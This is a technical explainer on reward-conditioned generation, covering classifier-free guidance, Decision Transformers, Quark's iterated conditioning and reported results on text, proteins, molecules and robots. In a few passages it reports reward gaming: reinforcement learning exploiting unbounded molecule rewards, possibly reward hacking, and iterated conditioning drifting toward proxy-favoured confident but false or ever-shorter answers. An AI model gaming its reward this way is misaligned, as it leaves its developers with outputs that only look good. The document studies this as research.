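A value function can lead to an action that appears nowhere in the data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, built a single-state task in which the agent picks a number *a* and earns 1 − *a*². The best choice is 0, which earns 1. The dataset contained only actions below −0.5 or above 0.5, so every recorded reward was under 0.75.

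Every recorded action satisfies |a| = √(1 − r), where r is its reward, and extending this formula to r = 1 gives a = 0. The Decision Transformer did not find the better actions, even when a second network chose its target. A value function trained on the same data learned the shape of the reward curve, and both methods that followed its slope chose better actions than any in the dataset.

One of these methods, action gradient, leaves the trained model alone. It starts from the model's action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the estimated value Q:

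$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s, a_i)$$

Here s is the state and η sets the step size. If the estimates were exact, starting at 0.5 with η = 0.1 would give 0.4, then 0.32, and about 0.05 after ten steps, for a reward of 0.997. The program then keeps the action with the highest estimated value.

The set-up helps the value function because the recorded actions lie on both sides of the gap. The value function only had to interpolate between them, while the conditioned model had to extrapolate to a label absent from its training data. If the data had contained only actions above 0.5, the value function would have had to extrapolate too, and its estimates could have been wrong in the region where the method searches for improvement.

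### Reviews and proteins

*Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (2021) set the task of generating reviews and proteins that score higher than every training sample. Its model, GENhance, represents a sequence of words or amino acids as a list of numbers, changes the numbers associated with the score, and turns the result back into a sequence. It did even better when the researchers added a few examples from beyond the original range.

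Padmakumar and colleagues tested score conditioning directly. They took Yelp reviews rated from 1 to 5 stars and trained only on those from 2 to 4. One model, based on the small language model T5-Base, rewrote a review to match a target score in its input. Their main method made ten small edits instead, using the "increase" and "decrease" tags. In some versions, a scorer trained on the same 2-to-4 range picked the best of several candidates. A separate model trained on all the ratings then judged whether each result had passed its target. Targets of 2.5 and 3.5 lay inside the training range, while 1.5 and 4.5 lay outside it:

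| Method | Scorer used while generating | Success inside the range | Success outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random replacement of words | No | 31.0% | 5.6% |
| One rewrite with a target score | No | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| Ten tagged edits | No | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| GENhance, best of 50 | Yes | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| Ten random replacements, best of five each time | Yes | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Ten tagged edits, best of five each time | Yes | 92.1% | 61.0% |

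The score-conditioned model extrapolated in one pass about four times as often as random replacement, but it failed in nearly four out of five attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it because its training pairs differed only slightly in score, while the test asked for larger changes. Padmakumar and colleagues think training on larger edits could have improved it.

Tagged edits rely on the same kind of change working at every level. Adding "really" before "good", for example, makes both three-star and four-star reviews more positive. The scorer raised success from 37.6% to 61.0%, although its training data had no one-star or five-star reviews. It only had to rank five similar candidates, which is easier than predicting their scores correctly.

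These results show more about how the models respond to unseen labels than about whether they can write better reviews than any they have read. Furious and ecstatic reviews are common on the web, so the pretrained models had probably learned to write them before this experiment and only needed the label to elicit them.

Proteins are a harder test. For ACE2, a human protein, the training data had stability scores from −4 to 10, where lower is more stable. With the scorer, 36.1% of the proteins made by tagged editing scored below −5, and 1.9% below −7. Without it, the figures were 6.2% and 0.2%. The researchers report that the scorer was reliable down to about −5, only slightly beyond its training range.

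The scorer helped less with a virus protein used in gene therapy. All the training examples had a fitness below zero, and the aim was to exceed zero. Tagged editing succeeded 22.3% of the time with the scorer and 18.8% without it. The scorer's correlation with measured fitness was 0.82 on its training data but only 0.34 on the fitter proteins held out for testing. Tagged editing's advantage over random replacement also shrinks if the user can test many samples. Among 10,000 generated proteins, the best 100 had an average fitness of 1.75 with tagged editing and the scorer, and 1.61 with a single random replacement. The success rates and average fitness values are based on another neural network's estimates.

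### Learning from a search

A developer can use a scorer to create better training data instead of using it during generation. In *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025) first run a random search that makes small changes to a sequence and tends to accept those that a scorer rates highly. They then train a model on selected steps of the search, mostly those that improved the score.

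A toy example shows how the model can outperform the search. The task is to find the string of 16 zeros and ones with the highest reward, which is 314.2. In 10,000 steps, the search got no higher than 244.7. A small network trained on about 2,000 steps that had raised the reward reached 314.2 in fewer than five steps, starting from all zeros.

This was possible because each position affects the reward independently. The best string has zeros in its first half and ones in its second. No recorded string sets every position correctly, but the recorded improvements show which way to set each one, so the network could combine what it learned about all sixteen. Proofs and programs seldom divide into independent parts like this, because changing one line can break another.

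On the ACE2 task, the trained model beat both the search that supplied its training data and the earlier methods at producing proteins outside the training range. Once trained, the model needs no outside search, but it depends on the search for its training data. The method also collects and scores new sequences, so it goes beyond one-round conditioning.

### Prompts that list scored solutions

A language model can also receive scored examples in its prompt, without any training on reward labels. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called OPRO, in which the prompt describes a problem in words and lists earlier solutions with their scores. The model proposes new solutions, an outside program scores them, and the best can be used in the next prompt. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested OPRO on fitting a line to data, finding short routes between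 cities, and writing instructions that help a language model answer questions. One successful instruction for school maths problems included the phrase "a little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach".

In each round, the model is asked for something better than the examples shown. In the instruction-writing task, it produced up to eight candidates at each step, and the evaluator scored each one. The best score so far can keep rising even if only one candidate in eight beats it, so the rise does not show how often the model exceeds its examples in a single attempt.

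How well the method works also depends heavily on the model. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes later tests in which smaller models had trouble using long lists of past attempts. Results were relatively good on problems with a symbolic or verbal structure and weak on problems that require tuning continuous numbers. The survey suggests that the method best suits solutions whose meaning can be put into words, such as instructions.

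### From robots to language models

Some of the evidence from games and robots should apply directly to language models. In both cases, the training loss includes no examples of a reward label that is missing from the data. A transformer that writes text can also give its reward token too little weight, and choosing among several responses helps only if at least one of them is good.

Other differences favour language models. For a robot controller, a target of 120 is only a number larger than those in its training data. A language model's training text includes descriptions of ten-out-of-ten essays and prize-winning proofs, so the model may already associate an unseen label with certain qualities. Those associations could mislead it, for instance if they link the highest praise with long words and confident claims. The text experiments above do not show how often this happens, because none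 of them involved requesting a better answer to a question.

Robots also have advantages that language models lack. A Decision Transformer subtracts each reward it receives from its target, so it can adjust if it falls behind, whereas a language model writing one answer usually gets a single score at the end. Robot actions are also continuous, so a program can increase a force slightly and follow the slope of a value function. Words are discrete, and the nearest equivalent is a small edit to the text. A language model that works as an agent over many turns and gets a reward for each stage would be closer to the robot case.

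When the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", no request can go above the range, so the question is again whether the model generalises across prompts. When higher scores are possible, they are harder to check for text than in a simulator. A simulator computes the true return even when it is higher than any in the data, so a record score on Seaquest is real. A reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, and it may be no more reliable there than the virus-protein scorer was on fitter proteins. Lucky labels are also still a risk, since the highest human ratings may come from the most generous raters.

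## Amplifying the effect of the reward label during sampling

A developer whose best label is "high" or "correct" cannot request anything better, but can make the model respond more strongly to that label. Classifier-free guidance does this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the label in the input, and exaggerating the difference. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced it for image generation in 2022. One network can learn both predictions if the developer leaves the label out of some training examples.

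Let p(y | x) be the model's probability for a response without the label, and p(y | x, high) its probability with the label. Guidance takes the ratio of the two, raises it to a power w and multiplies the unlabelled probability by the result:

$$p_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \mathrm{high})}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

Setting w to 0 ignores the label, and setting it to 1 gives plain conditioning. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y | x, high) / p(y | x) equals P(high | x, y) / P(high | x). The denominator P(high | x) is the same for every response to x, so the guided probability is proportional to p(y | x) · P(high | x, y)^w. Setting w to 3 is like requiring three independent raters to give the response a high label.

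In the running example with the top-fifth label, the ratios are 0 for A, 3 for B and 5 for both C and D:

| w | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.519 | 0.471 | 0.010 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.951 | 0.019 | 0.893 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.902 |

The label has a much larger effect under guidance than under plain conditioning, but C stays 49 times as probable as D at every w. Both always receive the high label, so the label contains no information about which is better. An ideal quantilizer that kept the top 5% of responses would also produce the last row.

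A more informative label would let D become more probable than C. Under Russo's scheme of random pass or fail labels, D passes every time and C passes 90% of the time, and D becomes more probable once w exceeds about 37. But a large power magnifies the network's errors. If the network overestimates a ratio by 10%, raising that ratio to the power of 37 produces a 34-fold overestimate.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, a method for steering robots with human preferences, prove that raising w cannot lower the average reward if better responses are always at least as likely to get the high label. The average changes with w at a rate of

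$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_w}\big(r,\ \log P(\mathrm{high}\mid x,y)\big)$$

Two quantities that rise together have a covariance of at least zero, so the average never falls. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact and that guidance acts on whole responses.

### Guidance one token at a time

A language model applies guidance to each token in turn:

$$\log p_w(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\left[\log p(y_t \mid x, \mathrm{high}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] + \text{constant}$$

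The constant makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, and it depends on the text so far. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating images from tokens, multiplies the token probabilities together to get the whole-response formula, but leaves out these constants. They cancel when w is 1, but generally not otherwise.

Token-level guidance can do much worse or much better than the whole-response formula predicts, depending on which responses share an opening. Suppose A and C begin with the same token, B and D begin with another, and the second token determines the response. Most responses that begin like C are A, so the high label makes their shared opening about a third as probable. With w at 3, guidance cubes that factor. The second token cannot offset this, because after this opening the labelled model already gives C a probability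 of 1. The guided model therefore produces B 98% of the time, and its average reward is 0.61, below the 0.68 of plain conditioning. With w at 20, it produces D 99% of the time, because the penalty on C's opening has removed C as an alternative.

### A guarantee of improvement

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) connected guidance to reinforcement learning through CFGRL, a method that uses labels based on advantage. The advantage A(s, a) of an action a in a state s is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from following the data policy in that state. For a single response to a prompt, it is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. In the running example, response A has an advantage of −0.135 and response D has an advantage of 0.665.

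Let π̂ be the data policy and f a bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The theorem states that a policy of the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)$$

earns at least as much as π̂, even over many steps. The probability of a high label can play the part of f. Raising f to any positive power preserves the conditions, so the guarantee covers every positive w. If f is the exponential function, the guided policy is also the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/w. The guarantee concerns the average return of the data policy, which is the easiest of the four thresholds to pass.

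Frans and colleagues tested guidance with flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. These models generate an action by refining random noise in steps, and guidance adjusts the direction of each step. In one set of experiments, the label was a goal, such as a place in a maze, so the model needed no estimates of value. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary goal conditioning. Raising w to 3 improved the success rate on 17 of 24 simulated tasks, lowered it on three, and increased the average from 16.6% to 22.2%. The largest gains included rises from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in moving a cube using camera images.

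Some tasks used two models, one to choose intermediate goals and one to reach them. Guiding both models raised a humanoid robot's success rate in a medium-sized maze from 23% to 64%, but lowered the success rate of a simple moving point in a large maze from 75% to 57%.

In the other set of experiments, a value function estimated each recorded action's advantage, and the label was "yes" if the estimate was zero or more. Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with other ways of turning the same value function into a policy. CFGRL had or tied for the highest average success rate on 13 of 17 tasks. On one task learned from human demonstrations, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the better of two alternatives.

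Frans and colleagues note that changing w could improve performance in these experiments, even though the ideal policy is the same for every positive w. With a yes/no label, f is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power does not change it. In the running example, B, C and D all have positive advantages, so the average reward would be 0.65 for any positive w. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains from a larger w. One possible reason for them is that a partly refined action may still turn out good or bad, so its chance of a "yes" lies between 0 and 1 and w affects how the model continues. Park and colleagues also point to analyses finding that guided diffusion does not generally sample from the distribution in the formula.

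### Guidance with numeric labels

A yes/no label discards information about how good an action is, but guidance with a numeric label has a different problem. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show that it pushes the model towards the requested value and away from anything higher. If each label y equals the advantage plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the guided policy satisfies

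$$\log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) - \frac{w}{2}\left(\frac{A(s,a)-y}{\sigma}\right)^{2} + \text{constant}$$

Asking for a reward of 0.9 with strong guidance would give C and actively avoid D.

Their solution is to compare a high label y₊ with a low label y₋, instead of comparing a labelled prediction with an unlabelled one. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, y_+)}{\pi(a \mid s, y_-)}\right)^{w} \;\propto\; \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)\right)$$

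A higher advantage now always helps. In the running example, with noise of 0.2 and labels of 0.8 and 0.4, raising w from 1 to 5 increases the average reward from 0.840 to 0.975, and D then makes up three-quarters of the responses. The model can thus favour its best response even though neither label is above the range of the data. These figures assume that the model has learned the exact probabilities, including those for D, but a dataset of 100 responses would usually not contain D. *MIRO* (2025) uses a similar contrast between high and low reward labels to guide an image generator.

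Zhou and Levine tested their method on 26 simulated manipulation tasks. On five versions of a 3×3 puzzle, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 1.5% for CFGRL and 2.9% for plain conditioning on advantage. CFGRL did better on another group of tasks, scoring 92.9% to their method's 86.0%.

Much of the improvement came from training. Labels had little effect on ordinary advantage-conditioned models. Moving the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as drawing new random noise. Zhou and Levine trained a network to learn the label's effect separately from its unlabelled prediction, and added training actions scored by the value function. On 20 of the 26 tasks, this network did about as well with plain conditioning as with either form of guidance. Contrasting high and low labels helped on the other six, where the data came mostly from near-expert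 demonstrations and the high labels requested fell outside the demonstrations' range.

### Molecules and changing rewards

In April 2026, Peysakhovich and Berman extended guidance to models that generate one token at a time and to reward functions chosen after training. They represented molecules as strings of characters and trained a 600-million-parameter language model on about 10 billion tokens. The input listed some of each molecule's 25 properties, such as its weight or number of rings. Over 99% of the strings the model generated were valid molecules, and on average they had more than 95% of the requested properties.

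A chemist may know how much one property is worth relative to another without knowing which combination is best. To guide the model with such a reward, the program takes n property lists from real molecules and scores each list. It rescales the scores so that lists better than average have positive weights and worse ones have negative weights. If r̂(y_i) is the weight of list y_i, the program then adds the following to the unlabelled log-probability of each possible next token x_t:

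$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{r}(y_i)\left[\log \pi(x_t \mid y_i, x_{<t}) - \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here γ sets the strength of the guidance. A token gains if good lists make it more probable and loses if bad lists do.

This method approximates weighting each token by the expected reward after choosing it. It averages logarithms, whereas the exact calculation takes the logarithm of an average, so it undervalues tokens whose ratios vary greatly between lists. It also draws its lists without accounting for the part of the molecule already written, which may have ruled some of them out.

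Peysakhovich and Berman had the language model Claude Opus propose 50 reward functions and kept 24. One rewards drug-likeness alone, while others balance up to four properties. For each function they worked out the ideal property list by inspection. They compared guidance with conditioning on that list, with best-of-four sampling, and with reinforcement learning trained and tuned separately for each function. A score of 0 is the unguided model's average, and 1 is the reward of the ideal list:

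| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the ideal list | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Guidance with 4 lists | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Guidance with 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Conditioning on the ideal list did best on the typical function. The longest reinforcement learning runs had a slightly higher mean only because of two functions, on which they scored 2.84 and 2.10. Without those two, the means are 0.72 for conditioning, 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.53 for guidance with 64 lists.

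The two exceptional functions have no maximum. One keeps rising as the molecule gets heavier, and the other as it dissolves more easily in fat. Reinforcement learning exploited this by producing valid but unusual molecules, which Peysakhovich and Berman could not rule out as reward hacking. Guidance reached 1.16 on one of these functions, but a score above 1 does not show that a molecule beat the best in the data, because for properties without a natural limit they set the ideal value at the 90th or 10th percentile of the training data.

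Conditioning on the ideal list did worse than both guidance and the longest reinforcement learning runs on four functions. Peysakhovich and Berman explain that these functions reward a high value of one property and a low value of another, although the two usually rise together. The ideal list therefore describes molecules that are rare in the training data or perhaps impossible. For example, on a function that rewards drug-likeness without high fat solubility, conditioning scored −0.14, worse than using no label, while guidance scored 0.59. Guidance draws on many lists that are common in the training data, so it does not have to request a single rare combination.

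Reinforcement learning also improved the unguided model much faster after the researchers had trained it for 50 steps to imitate the guided one. Longer imitation added little and eventually made the model diverge. Repeating the imitation between stretches of reinforcement learning was unstable, probably because the property-conditioned model no longer matched the molecules the policy was producing.

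The experiments use molecules partly because the qualities labelled in chat datasets, such as helpfulness and humour, rarely conflict. An assistant whose users all want the same helpful answer needs this kind of guidance less, since a developer can simply request high scores.

### How far guidance can go

Guidance multiplies the unlabelled probability, so a response outside the data policy's support keeps a probability of zero. Implementations often exclude more responses, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities is unreliable. Peysakhovich and Berman allow only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the unlabelled prediction. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar cut-off when using guidance to make language models follow their prompts. Such a cut-off could prevent a model from ever writing a response like D, if D depends on a rare token.

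Guidance has more room to extrapolate when actions are continuous. Suppose a robot usually lifts an object to about 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and its preferred attempts average 10.5 cm with the same spread. Guidance with w = 5 shifts the average to 12.5 cm, a height the robot previously exceeded in only about 1 of 160 attempts. Guidance can't extrapolate this way with words, because no token lies further along the line from "good" to "better".

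Rho and colleagues used this effect over several rounds of collecting new attempts and human preferences. A real robot went from carrying an object at 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. In simulated comparisons, repeatedly imitating the preferred attempts without guidance changed the robots' behaviour very little. But when the aim was to succeed more often at tasks the robots already completed about half the time, imitation alone did slightly better than guidance on two of three tasks. Too much guidance lowered the success rate on one simulated task to about 30%.

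Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, found a similar decline on some tasks when they built guidance into a policy gradient method. On two simple control tasks, performance kept improving as they raised the weight, up to 20 in one experiment, but on more complex simulated robots, performance dropped sharply at a weight of 1.3.

*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case by generating images from only the difference between the two predictions. The resulting images had excessively complex textures. Extreme guidance might likewise exaggerate the features that distinguish highly rated text answers, such as length or a confident tone, while weakening everything that good and bad answers share.

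Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because it needs two predictions for each token. The molecule method with 64 lists needs 65 predictions per token. As of May 2026, language models did not commonly use guidance when generating text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026).

A developer could instead use the same computation to draw two samples and keep the better one. In the running example, the best of two samples from plain conditioning averages 0.73, almost the same as whole-response guidance with w = 3. Best-of-two needs a scorer to rate each new response, while guidance uses only what the model learned from its labels.

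## Repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and conditioning

A scorer that can rate new responses can be used both to choose between them and to label them for another round of training. In iterated conditioning, the model generates responses conditioned on the highest label, the scorer rates them, and the model trains on the newly labelled responses before generating more. The argument that conditioning can only imitate depends on a fixed dataset, but here the dataset changes as the model improves.

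### Quark's cycle

Quark, the method that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a pretrained language model p₀ and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a response to each training prompt, with the token for the best group, r_K, in its input. A scorer rates each response, and the program adds it to a pool of everything the model has written so far. The pool starts with responses from p₀ without any token.
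2. The program sorts the whole pool by reward, divides it into K equal groups and gives each group a token.
3. The model trains on responses from every group, with the matching token in its input.

The second step re-sorts the pool, so a response in the top fifth can drop to a lower group when better ones are added. The top token therefore corresponds to a higher reward threshold each round, and nobody has to request a reward above the range of the data.

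Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\underset{(x,y)\in G_k}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)+\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_k,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here G_k is the k-th group. The first term is the loss from ordinary reward conditioning, and averaging over the groups weights them equally. The second is a KL penalty with the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. It grows steeply when the model assigns almost no probability to a token that the original model could have produced, which partly protects rare responses.

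### Five rounds on the running example

Suppose an ideal model trains only on the latest round's responses, without a KL penalty, and the high label marks the top fifth of them:

| Round | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.676 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.913 |
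| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

The top fifth always includes every sample of D, so D's probability rises fivefold each round until D fills the top fifth. By the second round, the average reward is above C's reward of 0.9. Because each round only multiplies existing probabilities, a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

This result depends on re-sorting. If the label had a fixed meaning, such as "a reward of at least 0.9", C and D would both always earn it, and C would stay 49 times as common as D after any number of rounds. Running k rounds with a fixed label has the same effect as guidance with w = k.

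If the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", an ideal model conditioned on "correct" gives only correct answers after one round, so further rounds cannot improve its accuracy. Repetition can help on such tasks only if the data is limited or the model fits it imperfectly.

Four rounds of conditioning on the top fifth of responses give the same policy as one round of conditioning on the top 0.16%, since 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Iteration therefore reduces the number of responses to generate and score, but does not improve on what one round could achieve with unlimited data. Finding D once takes about 1,000 samples from the data policy, 200 after one round, 40 after two and 8 after three.

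Small pools can still miss D. If each round has 100 responses and the model reproduces its training data exactly, the first pool lacks D nine times in ten. D then cannot appear in later rounds, and the process usually ends with C. If D appears even once in the first pool, it makes up at least a twentieth of the top group, and the process will almost certainly end with D. A real network usually gives some probability to responses absent from its training data, so it could still produce D in a later round.

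Quark's cumulative pool slows the rise in D's probability. If each round adds the same number of responses, the probability goes from 0.005 to 0.015, 0.035 and 0.07 over the first four rounds, and reaches 1 in the tenth. But the pool keeps good responses available once the model has found them, along with mediocre responses that were mistakenly given a top score.

Luck matters even when each round uses fresh ratings. Of the two responses in the earlier example, P always scores 0.8, while Q scores 1.0 a fifth of the time and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose they start with equal shares. If the top label goes to the highest-scoring tenth of samples, Q takes over in a single round. If it goes to the top quarter, Q's share shrinks by a fifth each round, so P gradually wins. If it goes to the top fifth, the shares stay the same. Repetition favours the response that earns the top label most often, which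 may not be the one with the highest average reward.

The same process also leads the model to responses that a proxy reward scores too highly. If D were the confident but false answer, true quality would peak after the second round and then fall.

### Quark's results against PPO

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2, using five groups and a commercial toxicity detector as the scorer. They compared it with their own implementation of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. For each of 10,000 test prompts, each model wrote 25 continuations:

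| Model | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so a lower number suggests more natural writing. Quark did slightly better than PPO on all three measures. Human judges found no overall difference in toxicity, rating Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's in another 12%. They rated Quark's text more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO's in 18%. These 2022 results with a small model show that iterated conditioning could compete with reinforcement learning at the time.

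In one variation of Quark, the researchers kept sampling from the original GPT-2 instead of the improving model, which amounts to one-round conditioning on a growing dataset. On validation prompts, 18.3% had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for normal Quark. Both versions used outside scores and reward tokens, so the gap comes from which model generated the responses. Choosing reward tokens at random during sampling also did much worse than always using the top one. With total training held fixed, sampling more often lowered toxicity further.

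Using more groups also reduced toxicity, but it made the text less like the original model's. Similarly, when the running example uses ten groups instead of five, D becomes dominant in three rounds.

The toxicity results do not show that Quark produced responses better than the best in the initial pool. GPT-2 produced no toxic continuation in 25 attempts for nearly half the test prompts, so the initial pool must have contained many harmless continuations. Quark improved the average and removed most of the worst outputs.

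In the sentiment test, the aim was to continue a negative opening in a positive way. GPT-2 did this 0.00% of the time over 2,500 test prompts with 25 continuations each, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 46.6% for Quark. If those 25 continuations count as the record for a prompt, Quark exceeded the second threshold, the best recorded response to the same prompt, on many prompts. It did not need to exceed the third threshold, since other prompts in its training pool must have had positive continuations. The classifier that measured success had also supplied the training reward, but human judges also found Quark's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in only 4%.

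### Labelling what the agent achieved

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) describes a similar cycle for agents that act over many steps. The agent first trains on recorded episodes. It then attempts the task with a high target return, and the program labels the new episode with the return the agent earned. If the target was 100 and the agent earned 60, the episode enters the training data labelled 60. New episodes gradually replace the oldest ones.

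Zheng and colleagues found that a plain Decision Transformer collapsed when they let it collect its own data. It always takes the same action in the same situation, so it has little chance of discovering anything. Their version, the online decision transformer, draws actions from a distribution, and training keeps the average randomness over a whole sequence, rather than at each step, above a set minimum. According to *OnDeFog* (2026), a later method built on this one, the agent can therefore explore where a poor action does little harm and remain precise elsewhere. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the online decision transformer was competitive with the best methods of its time and improved more than they did during the online stage.

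Repeated conditioning struggles when the initial data are poor. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, built a one-step task in which the agent chooses a number *a* between −1 and 1. The reward is (*a* + 1)² when *a* ≤ 0 and 1 − 2*a* when *a* > 0, so the best choice is 0, which earns 1. The recorded actions were all near −1 or 1, where the rewards are about 0 and −1. Repeated conditioning never found the best action, while a method that followed the slope of a learned value function found it quickly. Adding that method's gradient to the online decision transformer also worked.

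Yan and colleagues explain that the transformer learns how the action should change when the requested return changes. To improve step by step, however, the agent needs to learn how the return changes when the action changes. If requesting a high return produces poor actions, the resulting episodes contain little information about how to earn a high return.

In principle, selection could still move the actions towards the peak, because an action of −0.8 earns 0.04 and an action of −0.9 earns only 0.01. But the agent was conditioned on an expert-level return far above anything in its data. Yan and colleagues found that raising the target gradually did not solve the problem well either. They did not test relative labels like Quark's.

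Unlike continuous actions, words have no gradient to follow, so a policy gradient method for text also learns only from the responses it samples. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an advantage of value functions with continuous actions than for a general advantage of reinforcement learning.

### Feedback in words

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) kept Quark's cycle but replaced its reward tokens with phrases such as "nontoxic" and "very toxic". A pretrained model has already learned something about these phrases, whereas it has to learn a new token from scratch. On the toxicity task, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark.

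The paper also reports a 62% reduction compared with PPO, but that comparison is less sound. The toxicity detector had changed since 2022, and PPO's figure of 0.218 came from the old version. Rescoring with the newer version lowered Quark's figure from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's figure fell by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 50%.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers started from a 6-billion-parameter model trained on human-written references. In each round, the model wrote 96 summaries for each of about 2,000 posts and was then trained on ten per post, two from each of five quality groups. The researchers found it crucial to sort summaries separately for each post, because in a single ranking across all posts, a summary could rank highly just because its post was easy to summarize.

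| Summaries | Average reward-model score | Preferred to PPO by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 2.89 | not tested |
| Model before iteration | 2.89 | not tested |
| PPO | 3.38 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% |
| Textual feedback | 3.58 | 50% |

Both forms of iterated conditioning raised the average score well above that of the human references, using about a sixth as many posts as PPO. Quark also outscored PPO on the reward model, but when GPT-4 compared their summaries directly, Quark lost most of the comparisons. Textual feedback only tied with PPO. PPO's summaries were longer, which may have led GPT-4 to prefer them, but reward over-optimisation could also produce this pattern.

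None of these figures shows whether the final summaries beat the best ones from the first round. The best of 96 initial summaries for a post could easily have scored above 3.58, but the researchers did not report that score.

Luo and colleagues use whole critiques as labels. In each round of their online stage, the model answers about 2,000 prompts four times each, with a positive critique in its input. Another language model then writes a new critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answer with that critique as its label. The researchers then discard the data and sample again.

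These rounds raised maths accuracy from 28.8% to 38.7%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, reached 38.4%. The two methods effectively tied, since iterated conditioning led on three of the five benchmarks and trailed on two. On three tests of general reasoning, the average rose from 38.7% to 43.5% after one round and 47.8% after the online stage. GRPO reached 43.9%, or 47.5% when the model had first trained on filtered correct answers.

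An ideal model would get everything possible from "correct" labels in one round, so these gains probably reflect better fitting. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that when the model writes a wrong answer while conditioned on a positive critique, the answer receives a new, negative critique, so training on it targets the model's errors about what "correct" means. A fixed dataset contains the data policy's mistakes but not these new ones.

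The process can also amplify a preference that nobody intended. Some positive critiques praised answers for being concise. When given such critiques, the model wrote shorter answers, and the new critiques praised those for brevity too. Training then made the next answers even shorter. Average length fell and training became unstable. When the researchers removed critiques about length from those used to request answers, answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

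### A robot that practises

The largest test of the idea outside language comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. A value function trained on all the attempts so far estimates whether each action made success more likely. The model then trains on every action, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input according to that estimate, and attempts the task again with the positive label.

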